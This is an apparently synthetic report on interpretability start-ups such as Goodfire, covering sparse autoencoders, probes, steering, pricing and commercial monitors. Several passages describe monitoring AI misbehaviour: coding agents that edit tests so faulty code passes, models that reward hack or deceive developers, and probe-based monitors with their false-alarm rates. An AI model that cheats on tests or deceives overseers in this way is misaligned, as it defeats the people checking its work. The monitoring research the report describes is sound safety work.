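# Commercial interpretability companies: balancing product development and fundamental research

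## What interpretability companies do and who they are

Interpretability is the study of how an artificial intelligence (AI) model's internal computation produces its outputs. Universities and AI developers have researched it for years, and since about 2023 a handful of start-ups have tried to make a business of it. They sell software for inspecting and changing models, and some also send researchers to study a client's model for a fee. These companies need products that earn money soon, but the research that sets them apart from other software firms may not earn money until much later, if at all.

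Goodfire is the best documented of these companies. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in June 2024, according to a 2025 profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. Ho and Balsam came from RippleMatch, a recruiting-software business, and McGrath had co-founded the interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

### Reading a model's internals

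Engineers choose a language model's architecture but do not write its rules. Training automatically adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training text well. Each concept usually depends on many weights, which also serve other concepts. A developer with every weight can therefore reproduce each step of the arithmetic and still not be able to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

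Researchers look instead at what the weights do with a given input. When a model processes the remark "Oh great, another Monday meeting," each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations. A layer in a large model produces thousands of activations for every word or piece of a word, but in this example a layer produces only three, (2, 1, 3).

A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Suppose that in the toy model, sarcasm is the pattern (1, 0, 1) and meetings is the pattern (0, 1, 1). The activations (2, 1, 3) are then twice the sarcasm pattern plus once the meetings pattern, so they represent sarcasm strongly and meetings more weakly. Goodfire's first product, Ember, put the same idea to practical use. Contrary Research describes one example in which the software adds up the strengths of several sarcasm features for each tweet and keeps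 the tweets whose total is more than 1.0.

Nobody knows the patterns in advance. To find them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features out of many. Training minimises the sum of two costs:

‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here h is the list of activations, dᵢ is the pattern for feature i, fᵢ (never negative) is that feature's strength, and λ sets how heavily training penalises using features. The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. Many mixtures could add up to (2, 1, 3), and the second term favours those that use features less. For the Monday remark, an SAE with five features might return 2 for sarcasm, 1 for meetings, and 0 for cooking, law and French. The patterns come without names, so people or other language models label each one by looking at the texts that activate it, and the labels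 can be wrong.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether a given property is present. Training on labelled examples of sarcastic and sincere remarks might produce the multipliers (1, −1, 1), which give the Monday remark a score of 2 − 1 + 3 = 4. A sincere remark about the same meeting, with activations (0, 1, 1), scores 0, so a cut-off at 2 separates them. Probes take few resources to build, but each one detects only the property its builder chose in advance. SourcePulse's *wisent-guard*, a summary of software from the start-up Wisent, describes a commercial version whose classifiers learn from the activations of paired harmful and harmless phrases.

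Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Subtracting twice the sarcasm pattern from (2, 1, 3) leaves (0, 1, 1), the activations of the sincere remark, so the model replies as if the speaker meant it. Steering can also check the other methods. A probe may have detected the words "Oh great" rather than sarcasm, and if changing the pattern doesn't change the replies, the model was probably not relying on it. Steering is less precise in real models than in the toy example, because patterns overlap and changing one disturbs others. Even so, in *Announcing RepE Chat*, the AI security company Gray Swan demonstrated steering a model towards truthful answers and reported noticeable gains on truthfulness benchmarks.

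### White-box access

Each of these techniques needs white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and activations. A customer who uses a closed model through its developer's online interface can only send and receive text, and cannot record the model's activations. An interpretability company can work on open-weight models, which anyone may download, and on models its clients own. To work on other closed models, it needs the developer's permission.

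Goodfire's products have followed these limits. Ember ran on two of Meta's open Llama models, the larger of which has 70 billion weights. Recording activations at that size was an obstacle, and Contrary Research names computing power and efficient code as the bottlenecks. By February 2026 Goodfire was publishing on how to record activations from a model with a trillion weights. Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, has since said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that Goodfire has reproduced one of its training-data techniques at the scale of Kimi K3 and GLM, two large open-weight model families from China. He argues that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed and that interpretability no longer deserves its reputation as a science of toy models. Balsam is selling the technology, and recording a large model's activations is an engineering result that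 does not show how much anyone understands of them. But his argument about access is sound as far as it goes, because an outside company loses less by working on open models as those models improve.

Interpretability companies still have to negotiate access to closed models. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations, including Goodfire, examine its internal models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI may share materials including model checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training), source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) judged the details of Goodfire's part to be the vaguest of the four and questioned what "deep access" meant.

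Testers can partly get around the restriction by locating harmful features in an open model, searching for prompts that activate them, and trying those prompts on a closed model. Contrary Research lists this as one of Ember's uses. The method may expose a weakness in the closed model, but it cannot show what happened inside it.

### The companies

Several of the descriptions that Contrary Research gave in 2025 have since gone out of date. All six companies below are for-profit businesses.

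| Company | Founded | Legal form and early backing | First product | Latest business on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | 2024 | For-profit, venture capital | Ember, a hosted service for finding and steering features | Silico, a platform for training and debugging models, and paid research engagements |
| Tilde | 2024 | For-profit, venture capital | Sieve, a pipeline for applying SAEs | Research on how models are built and trained, to judge by its 2026 hiring |
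| Leap Labs | 2023 | For-profit, philanthropic grants | A planned "universal interpretability engine" | Discovery Engine, which looks for patterns in scientific data |
| Reticular | 2024 | For-profit | Visualisation and steering tools for protein models | The same tools, as of 2025 |
| Wisent | 2025 | For-profit, venture capital | Tools for steering language models | A free steering library, beside unrelated software projects |
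| Guide Labs | – | For-profit, venture capital | Clarity, a platform on the company's own model | Clarity, in invitation-only preview since June 2026 |

Goodfire has changed its main product from Ember, which offered direct control of individual features, to Silico. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents Silico as a workspace for debugging and training models, with an AI agent that plans and runs the experiments. It began as an internal tool, and The Cognitive Revolution reports that Goodfire sells it by the seat alongside research engagements, in which Goodfire's engineers work on a client's model. Verdantix, a research and advisory firm, describes one version that individual researchers can download and another that a company can install on its own infrastructure. The installed version also eases the problem of access, because a client does not have to send its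 weights elsewhere.

Goodfire has also changed how it describes itself. In early 2025, it wrote in *About Us* that it was "building the platform to decode and interact effectively with advanced AI." It now introduces itself as a research company, though it has a more general platform to sell than before. Neither description gives much information about how its employees spend their time.

Leap Labs made the clearest change of direction. When Jessica Rumbelow applied for seed funding, she proposed a system to automate interpretability for many kinds of model, with commercial applications to sustain long-term research. Open Philanthropy's *Leap Labs interpretability research* records a grant of $230,000 for that work. The company's paper *The Discovery Engine* describes its later product, which applies deep learning to a client's dataset and then uses interpretability techniques to extract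 the relationships it has learned. According to The AI Conference, the company chose agricultural biology and materials science as its first markets. This approach doesn't require access to anyone else's model, but it means that Leap Labs no longer works on explaining the models other people deploy.

There are weaker signs that Tilde Research is moving towards building better models, with interpretability as one means to it. In *ML Researcher*, an undated job advertisement, the company gave its mission as "moonshot, applied interpretability solutions." In its advertisement for summer 2026, it still calls itself an interpretability company but asks for expertise in areas such as model architectures, optimisers (the procedures that adjust weights during training) and reinforcement learning. Job advertisements are weak evidence, however, and a company that studies how models learn would want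 some of the same skills.

Wisent started with open-source safeguards, a chatbot that consumers could edit and a diagnostics platform for businesses, according to its *Founding ML Engineer*. Its public code still includes its free steering library, but now also includes a tool that disguises a web browser's identity and a dashboard for an "AI agent economy." Little of the newer public work concerns the inside of models, though public code does not show where a company's revenue comes from.

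Reticular worked on models of proteins, using SAEs to let researchers steer structural properties such as how much of a protein's surface is exposed to water. Unlike all the others, Guide Labs builds a language model that is meant to be interpretable from the start. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) contrasts this with interpretability "bolted on post-hoc." A customer can trace an output back to the input or the training data, on the company's terms, but has to use an 8-billion-weight model to do so.

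### Monitoring vendors, in-house teams and nonprofits

An older group of companies also promises to make AI understandable. Arthur and Arize sell monitoring software that records a deployed model's inputs and outputs and warns the customer when its behaviour drifts. Weights & Biases, founded in 2017 and now part of the cloud company CoreWeave, offers dashboards for tracking experiments and training runs. Traditional explainability software estimates how much each input contributed to a decision, often by varying the inputs and measuring how the output changes. Much of this software works without access to a model's internals, which makes it far easier to sell across many models. It can show that a chatbot has begun to give bad answers, and perhaps which inputs provoke them, but not what computation produced them.

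Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have their own interpretability researchers, who can study the companies' closed models without first finding a customer. According to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Ho argues for an independent company because research across many laboratories and kinds of model makes faster progress. In-house researchers still face some of the pressure to produce useful work that a start-up feels from its investors. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says he now wants research tested on objective tasks because researchers fool themselves easily and even a true insight may be of no use. He denies that this is a turn to applied work, and keeps a place for research driven by curiosity.

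Nonprofits such as Transluce also build tools for understanding models, and are funded largely by donations. Transluce is another of the four organisations in OpenAI's programme and will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's part of the programme is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has promised two public reports. Legal form does not fully explain this difference in audience, since Apollo has a for-profit arm.

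### The argument over profit

Ho set out the case for companies of this kind before Goodfire existed, in the December 2023 post *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*. He wrote that venture capital could let a safety organisation grow faster than a nonprofit, which depends on donors, and would attract people whom nonprofits do not reach. He also expected demand, guessing by comparison with finance and cybersecurity that a mid to high single-digit percentage of all AI spending would go to risk and compliance. In his view, a start-up could begin with its customers' short-term safety problems, which would prepare it to work on long-term ones.

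Ho warned that a company which funds safety research from another line of business needs a market where the research is "truly linked to the success of the business." He favoured the public benefit corporation, a for-profit form with a stated public purpose. He wrote that interpretability was "quite early" and would probably have to reach customers as open-source packages, with charges for security and support.

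A representative of Apollo Research, then a nonprofit, replied under Ho's post with a concern about incentives. He imagined an organisation that builds a product only to fund its research. Whenever the two compete for staff, the product gets them, because the company's survival depends on it. Investors who came for the product and staff who want to ship it then make the choice hard to reverse, and each step looks reasonable at the time. He thought profitable safety work was possible but hard. Another commenter answered that avoiding the pressure to make a profit helps only people with another source of money, which most alignment researchers lacked. The disagreement has continued in later posts. *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org?* sides with Apollo, arguing that for-profits "massively distort your incentives" because customers pay for their own benefit and seldom for the world's,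 whereas nonprofit donors usually share the organisation's aim. *Don't default to nonprofit* defends income from users as a test of whether the work helps anyone, and notes that Apollo later created its for-profit arm in order to grow.

Other sceptics doubted that there was anything to sell. *Why Is No One Trying To Align Profit Incentives With Alignment Research?* had urged researchers to start businesses because donations were scarce. One researcher replied that he had spent three months trying. He had pitched a venture firm and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and both told him his ideas were not far enough along, which he accepted. He had needed 24 days of concentrated work to explain a one-layer network that only sorted inputs into two classes, and a one-layer language model was proving harder. He also had not found an ideal first customer, because a user who gets a bad answer from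 a language model can often just run it again.

The first of these objections has become weaker since 2023. SAEs extract usable features from large models without a complete account of how the models work. He had set himself a higher standard, but this was enough to build Ember on. His objection about customers does not depend on the state of the science, because even a company that reads a model's features accurately may find that its clients have a cheaper way to get the behaviour they want.

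## What customers pay for

Since December 2024, Goodfire has charged by the token, by the project and by the seat. It also builds monitors that run alongside a deployed model. These suit a fourth arrangement, in which the model's host pays.

| Way of charging | Customer supplies | Company's work | Customer gets back | Costs that grow with sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted interface, by the token | Text, and a choice of features to find or change | Runs an open model and its SAE | The altered model's replies, or feature strengths | Computing |
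| Research engagement | Weights, data and a problem with the model | Researchers study the model | Findings, and sometimes a changed model | Researchers' time, computing |
| Software seats | Weights, data and code | Maintains a platform and its research agent | Results of experiments and diagnostics | Computing, some support |
| Monitoring at a model host | A running model | Trains and updates probes | A score or warning for each output | Little per token, more per model |

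### Ember and the price of a token

Ember was an interface that other software could call over the internet, and Goodfire charged for each token (a word or piece of a word) that passed through it. Goodfire's *Quickstart* explains how a developer with a key and a few lines of code could search for features, change their strengths and save the result as a variant of the model. In one demonstration, Goodfire used three features, including "business expansion," to sort financial texts by sentiment with 75% accuracy. Contrary Research describes another in which turning down the features for celebrities made the model describe Brad Pitt only as "a human who designs and creates things."

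Goodfire's *Trial Pricing* lists closed-beta rates of $0.18 per million tokens for the Llama model with 8 billion weights and $0.88 for the one with 70 billion. By 2025 the rates had roughly doubled, to $0.35 and $1.90. Cerebras, a chip and hosting company, ran the same two models without interpretability tools. Its *Exploration Tier Details* lists August 2025 prices of $0.10 per million tokens for the smaller model, and $0.85 for input and $1.20 for output on the larger one. Goodfire therefore charged 3.5 times as much for the smaller model, and about 1.9 times as much for the larger one, assuming an equal mix of input and output. Cerebras uses its own chips and may have lower costs, so the gap is only a rough measure of what customers paid for access to features.

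Goodfire released its SAEs, one for each model, for anyone to download, and a customer with enough hardware could have run them without Ember. Customers therefore paid extra for hosting, feature search and convenience, all of which a larger hosting company could offer.

Goodfire also limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. Contrary Research takes the strict limits as evidence that computing was the main cost. The overall cap is weak evidence for this, because it allowed 72 million tokens a day, while Cerebras capped customers on its exploration tier at 50 million. The limits on particular functions are stronger evidence. Goodfire allowed 1,000 searches a minute but only 30 requests a minute to the function that chooses features and strengths automatically, which suggests that this function was expensive to run.

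The cap also limited revenue from each customer. A customer who ran the larger model at the limit continuously for a year would have used about 26 billion tokens and paid about $50,000. Few would come close to that, since most software is busy for only part of the day. Goodfire could have raised the limit for a large client, but its computing costs would have risen too.

Ember no longer appears to be a separate product. In April 2025 Goodfire added a note to the launch announcement saying that Ember had grown into a general platform for many kinds of model. API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, an entry in a directory of software interfaces, describes the company as consolidating the work into Silico. By September 2026 the product menu on Goodfire's website listed only Silico, with versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. It is unclear whether existing customers can still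 use their Ember keys.

### Research engagements

Goodfire staffs its engagements with what The Cognitive Revolution calls forward-deployed research engineers, and an engagement can easily cost seven figures. A client can start smaller with Goodfire's *Pilot Agreement*, which combines a software trial with professional services so that both sides can consider a longer contract.

At that price, one engagement brings in as much as twenty Ember customers running at the cap all year. It also gives Goodfire's researchers white-box access to a model they might never otherwise see, and a problem that a customer will pay to solve. When Goodfire announced its funding round in February 2026, it said that it worked with customers in a shared environment and used the same software for them as for its own research, so a tool built for one client can be ready for the next.

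Under Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use*, which also cover research services, the client keeps its weights, data and code, while Goodfire keeps the tools and methods it develops during the work. The client owns reports and analyses that come out of its own use of the platform, but Goodfire owns the analyses it creates in providing its services. A client paying mainly for an analysis would have good reason to settle ownership in its order form, which overrides the general terms on such matters.

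The client also carries most of the risk that the research finds nothing useful. Goodfire does not promise that the work will achieve any intended result, and limits its total liability to what the client paid in the previous twelve months. Some AI companies charge by results instead. Intercom's customer-service agent, for example, costs $0.99 for each conversation it resolves, according to Focused Chaos' *How I'm Pricing an AI Product*, a founder's account of setting his own prices. An interpretability company would struggle to charge this way because, if a client's model improves after an engagement, the client's own engineers have probably changed it too, and the two sides would have to agree on who deserved the credit.

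Each engagement takes up researchers' time that Goodfire could otherwise spend on other clients or open-ended research, so revenue from engagements grows only about as fast as the company can hire. Skilled people are also part of what the largest clients want. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* that Goodfire is sending researchers into OpenAI, where they will use Goodfire's platform to monitor models during training. Whether OpenAI is paying for this, and how much, has not been disclosed.

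### Silico and the price of a seat

Goodfire released Silico in April 2026. The Cognitive Revolution gives the enterprise price as $1,000 per seat per month, or $12,000 a year. A $1 million engagement therefore brings in as much as about 83 seats held for a year:

$1,000,000 ÷ ($1,000 × 12) ≈ 83.3

Seats and engagements that bring in equal revenue can earn different profits. Focused Chaos cites an estimate by Bessemer, a venture capital firm, that AI companies keep 50–60% of their revenue after the direct costs of serving customers, compared with 80–90% for older subscription software. Suppose that Goodfire keeps $6,600 a year from each seat, or 55% of the price, and spends $700,000 on staff and computing for a $1 million engagement. About 45 seats would then match the $300,000 left from the engagement. Goodfire has published neither the 55% nor the $700,000, so both are guesses, but the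 calculation shows why a company might prefer seats even when engagements bring in far more money per client.

Revenue from seats has to cover the cost of developing a standard product, which engagements do not require. In an engagement, a researcher who finds that the usual method fails on a client's model can try another. Software has to work for unfamiliar users on models its developers have never examined. Goodfire advertises Silico for all types of AI model and lists general tasks, such as checking a model for signs of undertraining or testing whether a prediction depends on a quirk of the dataset. Making those checks reliable for language, proteins and robots is expensive, and most of the expense comes before the first seat is sold.

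Goodfire is using Silico's research agent to address the shortage of researchers. The company built the platform for its own staff, and by October 2025 it was publishing lessons from using agents in interpretability research. The platform runs experiments and handles other tasks that a client would otherwise need specialists for, including managing a cluster of processors and validating a finding. If this works, a client's engineer can ask why a model fails on certain inputs and get an answer without help from Goodfire's staff. Goodfire could then sell its researchers' methods to many clients.

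Some evidence suggests that people are still needed. Goodfire asks prospective customers to request access to Silico, and the terms of use provide for "field engineering support" and research services alongside the software. A client with no interpretability experience may also find it hard to tell a good result from a merely plausible one, and would naturally ask a researcher at Goodfire. All this is common for new business software, so it may reflect how new Silico is more than any failing of the agent.

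The agent also replaces one cost with another, because every experiment uses computing power and a curious customer may run hundreds. The amount of computing also depends on the client's model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains that current models are harder to study than the small ones researchers often use, because they are very large, have more complex architectures and reason over many steps. Two customers who pay for the same number of seats could therefore cost Goodfire very different amounts. Focused Chaos warns that under a flat fee a company can lose money on its best customer. Goodfire protects itself by including a fixed amount of usage in each order and charging for anything above it, so Silico's pricing combines seats and usage. Clients who install Silico on their own infrastructure presumably pay much of the computing bill themselves.

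Customers who buy a seat give Goodfire data as well as a fee. The terms grant Goodfire a permanent licence to train and improve Silico using records of customers' work on the platform, including their instructions, the agent's actions and evaluation results. In doing so, it may not identify the customer or reveal confidential information, and it may use the customer's weights only to provide the service. Goodfire advertises an agent that "learns over time," and these records give it material to learn from. They also partly substitute for the experience researchers gain in customer engagements, although they show what a customer tried and not always why.

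The smaller interpretability companies offer few prices to compare with these. Wisent gives its steering library away, and Guide Labs admits customers to Clarity by invitation. Weights & Biases is a better comparison because it sells to many of the same engineers. Its *Current pricing*, an internal note from 2022, records enterprise deals at $200 to $350 and suggests a list price of $400, apparently per user per month. Silico costs two and a half times that list price, but it plans and runs experiments, whereas Weights & Biases mostly records experiments that customers run on their own processors.

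The same note describes a change from limiting seats to limiting hours of computing, at first through caps, with hourly charges to come later. The company had low costs per seat but had still decided that the number of users was a poor measure of usage. Weights & Biases gave academics unlimited free seats but charged them for storage. Goodfire plans special prices and grants for safety researchers, and will also have to decide who pays for their computing.

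### Monitoring at the model host

A probe works on the model's activations, so a business that rents a model from a cloud company usually cannot attach one itself. The obvious buyer is therefore the host, which can use the probe itself or resell it as an extra. Companies that run their own models can buy probes directly. Goodfire reported in October 2025 that it had put probes into production with Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, to detect personal information.

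This service is the cheapest of the four to expand. In a layer with 8,000 activations, a simple probe performs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 70 billion, so the probe adds less than a millionth to the computation. Supporting new models costs more, because each model stores a concept in a different pattern and Goodfire has to train and test the probe again whenever the host adds or updates a model. A host with one popular model would therefore be a much more profitable client than a host with fifty obscure ones.

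How much a host will pay depends on the alternative, which is to have a second language model read the outputs. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), which presents probes for catching models that cheat on their tasks, calls this approach "slow and prohibitively expensive." It mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. If each were 2,000 tokens long, reading them all at Cerebras' 2025 input prices would cost about $96,000 with the smaller Llama model and $820,000 with the larger one. A leading AI developer could afford either. But agents often produce far longer transcripts, and at 100,000 tokens each, reading them with the larger model would cost about $41 million. Goodfire's claim is much stronger for long-running agents than for ordinary chatbots, assuming that the probe catches as much as the second model would. Any fall in the price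 of running language models also lowers what Goodfire can charge.

### Undisclosed revenue

Goodfire has not disclosed its total revenue, how many seats it has sold, how many engagements it has carried out, what it earns from monitoring or what it earned from Ember. Even a revenue total would be hard to interpret without a breakdown by source. Sales of $10 million a year could come from ten large engagements or from about 830 seats, and the engagements would require many more researchers.

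The mix also affects annual recurring revenue (ARR), the figure software companies most often give investors. ARR is the yearly value of subscriptions and repeating contracts at their current rate. Eighty-three seats would add $1 million to Goodfire's ARR, while a single $1 million engagement would add nothing unless the contract repeats.

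## Monitoring and editing language models: when the product needs deep research

Goodfire uses its research to sell its monitors, but a monitor's basic component is a probe, which any engineer with white-box access can build with free software. If a home-made probe works about as well as Goodfire's, the research gives the company little protection from competitors, even if it contributes to science. The evidence favours simple methods for most of what customers buy today.

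### From labelled examples to an alert

Suppose a company wants to know when its coding agent cheats, for example by editing a test so that faulty code passes. Its engineers first collect labelled examples, perhaps 500 sessions in which the agent cheated and 500 in which it didn't. They run each session through the model and save the activations from one layer. Then they fit a classifier, often a logistic regression, which turns the activations h at each token into a score between 0 and 1:

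p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w holds one multiplier for each activation, like the (1, −1, 1) in the sarcasm probe, and b shifts all the scores up or down. Standard software fits the classifier by choosing w and b so that the cheating sessions score high and the honest ones score low.

The engineers still have to combine thousands of token scores into one score for the session, by averaging them or taking the highest. They also choose a threshold, using examples they kept out of training. A lower threshold catches more cheating but flags more honest work. When a session scores above the threshold, the system raises an alert, which may stop the agent or send the session to a person or another model for review.

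Linear probes work surprisingly well for what Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls "the dumbest possible technique." *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, a 2025 study, trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise exchanges that might lead to significant harm. On real conversations, the probes did about as well as medium-sized language models, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

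The researchers improved the probes further with a little data from the setting where the probes would run. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation above a randomly chosen harmless one. According to a forum post of the same title, 32 labelled examples raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than the score of a prompted Llama model with 70 billion weights. One person could label 256 conversations in a few days. The customer already has the conversations, so it doesn't need to hire an interpretability company to make this improvement.

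### The Baseten monitor and its false alarms

In October 2026 Goodfire published results from a monitor for users of Baseten, which hosts AI models for other businesses. Goodfire reported that it checked 1,500 sessions of Kimi K3 for $51, compared with $233 for a checker that uses a language model. It also reported that the monitor caught 94% of the bad sessions and flagged 8.7% of the safe ones.

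The probe-based monitor cost 3.4 cents per session, compared with 15.5 cents for the model-based checker. This roughly 4.6-fold saving is useful but far less than a factor of a million. The million-fold figure counts only the computation a probe adds to a model that is already running, while Goodfire's 3.4 cents presumably also covers other work, such as running the model to obtain the activations.

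The error rates matter more than the price, because most sessions are safe. Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 is bad and a customer monitors 100,000 sessions. Of these, 100 are bad and 99,900 are safe:

True alarms: 100 × 0.94 = 94

False alarms: 99,900 × 0.087 ≈ 8,690

Share of alarms that are right: 94 / (94 + 8,690) ≈ 1.1%

A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 730 hours to find 94 bad sessions. The monitor is far more useful for an agent that misbehaves often. If 1 session in 10 were bad, it would raise 9,400 true alarms and 7,830 false ones, so about 55% of its alarms would be right.

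A customer can still use the monitor as a filter and send only the flagged sessions to a language model for a second check. At Goodfire's prices, monitoring 100,000 sessions would cost $3,400, and checking the roughly 8,780 flagged sessions would cost about $1,360. Checking every session with the language model would cost about $15,500, more than three times the combined cost. If the second check kept all 94 true alarms and wrongly confirmed 1% of the false ones, about half of the confirmed alarms would be correct. The 6% of bad sessions that the monitor missed would not reach the second check.

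Other developers have arrived at the same design. In 2025, Anthropic studied multi-stage classifiers in which a lightweight filter removed inputs that were almost certainly safe. A research roundup, *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, describes a production system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% to a stronger second stage. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38%, and needed a fortieth of the computation of the developer's exchange classifier. Testers found no universal jailbreak (a single method of getting past the safeguards on many different requests) in more than 1,700 hours of attempts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers also got the best accuracy with little computation by pairing probes with prompted language models. They report that their findings informed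 the probes now running in Gemini, Google's main language model. Goodfire's monitor is a reasonable product, but the largest developers can evidently build their own.

### Rakuten's personal-data detector

The Rakuten monitor is a better test of whether advanced interpretability helps, because Goodfire compared several methods on the same task. Rakuten wanted to find personal information in messages to its AI agent before the data went further. According to Latent Space, a podcast on AI engineering, one aim was to avoid sending private data to outside providers. Missing a customer's address was worse than flagging a harmless word. Goodfire couldn't train on real customers' data, so it trained the detector on synthetic messages in English and Japanese and had to hope it would also work on real ones.

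Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how each message passes through a "sidecar," a small Llama model (8 billion weights) that runs beside the agent's main model. An SAE turns the activations from the sidecar's twelfth layer into the strengths of 32,768 features, and a classifier uses them to label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. Goodfire therefore needs no access to the main model, but the detector only classifies text using the sidecar's activations, so it provides no information about what the main model is computing.

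On real messages, the SAE probe found more personal information than probes on the raw activations did, and its accuracy fell less between synthetic and real data. Rakuten put it into production, which Goodfire calls the first known business use of SAEs as a safeguard for language models. Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model, on the same synthetic data. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe when the task was to mark exactly where each item began and ended, and beat it when marking half of an item was enough.

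Goodfire found the SAE probe 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1 when those models read the messages and achieved comparable accuracy. On a page for prospective customers, it gives the range as 15 to 500 times. Neither comparison includes DeBERTa, which would probably be even cheaper to run because it is a smaller model.

Probing the small sidecar model's activations worked much better than prompting the same model for an answer. Prompting gave an F1 score of 51%, while the SAE probe scored 96%. F1 combines the share of items found with the share of flags that are right. The model contained information that the prompt did not extract, although Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning can also work for this task.

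Goodfire says that clients shouldn't buy the probe for some uses. It argues that probes are useful because a client can add more of them to the same sidecar at almost no extra cost, without affecting the existing ones. To add a task to a fine-tuned model, a client has to either retrain it, which risks making it worse at its old task, or run a second model. This is a good argument for a business with dozens of rules to enforce, but it applies just as well to ordinary probes, which the business could build without an SAE.

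### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Goodfire was surprised that the SAE probes won. Kantamneni and colleagues' *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) had found that classifiers trained on SAE features did not usually beat those trained on raw activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that SAE probes also generalized less well to data unlike their training examples, and announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority.

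Goodfire offers several possible reasons for the difference. The gap between synthetic and real messages may have been larger than in the earlier tests. Its SAE had eight times as many features as the layer had activations, compared with 32 times as many in most earlier work. It classified single tokens, while the earlier studies classified whole prompts. Many of the messages were in Japanese, which the sidecar doesn't officially support. When Goodfire tested on English alone, the ordinary probe did better, which suggests that language explains part of the result. Language can't be the whole explanation, because SAE probes generally did better even in English when Goodfire deliberately mislabelled some of the training data.

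Tilde also reported in 2024 that its Sieve pipeline beat ordinary probes on a programming task with limited data. Both favourable results come from companies that had SAE products to sell, while the unfavourable ones come from researchers who did not. This is a reason for caution, but the favourable results may still be right. Goodfire published the comparison with DeBERTa even though it was against the company's interest, and its staff discussed on Latent Space why SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detecting hallucinations and harmful intent.

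Work from 2026 has mostly confirmed the case for simple probes but has also shown where they need improvement. Google DeepMind made its Gemini probes more reliable by changing how they combine token scores and by training them on more varied data. According to Astral Codex Ten, feature maps have generally failed to outperform simpler methods on practical tasks such as lie detection.

In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata raised a different doubt about SAEs, arguing that the neurons of large language models are already mostly legible. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of each neuron) have one main function. If he is right, researchers may often be able to read the neurons directly instead of training a second network to find features. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*,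 considers the work important but warns that the often-repeated jump from 1.7% to 90% of neurons being interpretable is not a like-for-like comparison.

None of this undermines ordinary probes. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that the simple account of features behind SAEs is wrong, but a linear classifier can still read the features. A company and its competitors can therefore keep selling working probes while their researchers change their minds about the theory.

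### Editing a model's behaviour

Steering has stronger competition than monitoring because a customer can prompt a model to behave differently. AxBench, a benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2025, compared prompting, fine-tuning, and methods that alter a model's activations. Prompting steered models most effectively, followed by fine-tuning, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were not competitive.

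Goodfire's demonstrations have not always helped its case. On Latent Space, its staff steered Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, by turning a "Gen-Z slang" feature on and off while the model was running. Steering a model of that size live is impressive engineering, but the demonstration didn't show an advantage over prompting, since users can simply ask Kimi K2 for slang.

A better use is to correct behaviour that instructions don't reliably change. A user can tell a model not to make things up, but the model may not detect when it is doing so. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Balsam and McGrath discuss a probe that detects hallucinations, using a signal the user doesn't have, and steers the model away from them as it runs. The probe can also supply a training reward.

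SAEs can also help an engineer understand what a steering method will change. *Making Linear Probes Interpretable* trained a probe on SAE features with a penalty that reduced most of its multipliers to zero. The remaining features showed what the probe relied on, which made it possible to remove the ones that didn't belong and use the rest to build a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's activations. These features are more informative than several thousand unlabelled numbers, but they don't show that the edited model will perform better than a well-prompted one.

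### Protection from competitors

Hosts can copy published methods quickly. Fireworks AI, another company that runs models for businesses, built its own version of the J-lens, a tool that ranks the words a model's activations lean towards. It fitted the tool to Kimi K3 with 14 passages of text, tried it on ten examples that Anthropic had released with a study, and reported "the same kinds of signals." Fireworks would need to test more examples and measure error rates before anyone could rely on such a tool as a product. But a host already has the weights, the processors, the customers and engineers who run the largest models every day. Goodfire's work on recording activations at that scale therefore protects Goodfire mainly from small start-ups.

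Many other monitoring companies don't use activations and look only at what a model writes and does. According to Inc. Russia, Y Combinator has funded 106 companies connected with monitoring AI agents. In February 2026, Apollo Research launched Watcher, a monitor that checks a coding agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. A fast filter passes suspicious actions to a more specialised check, which can block them or ask a person. Watcher works with agents built on closed models, while Goodfire would need the developer's permission to attach a probe to such a model.

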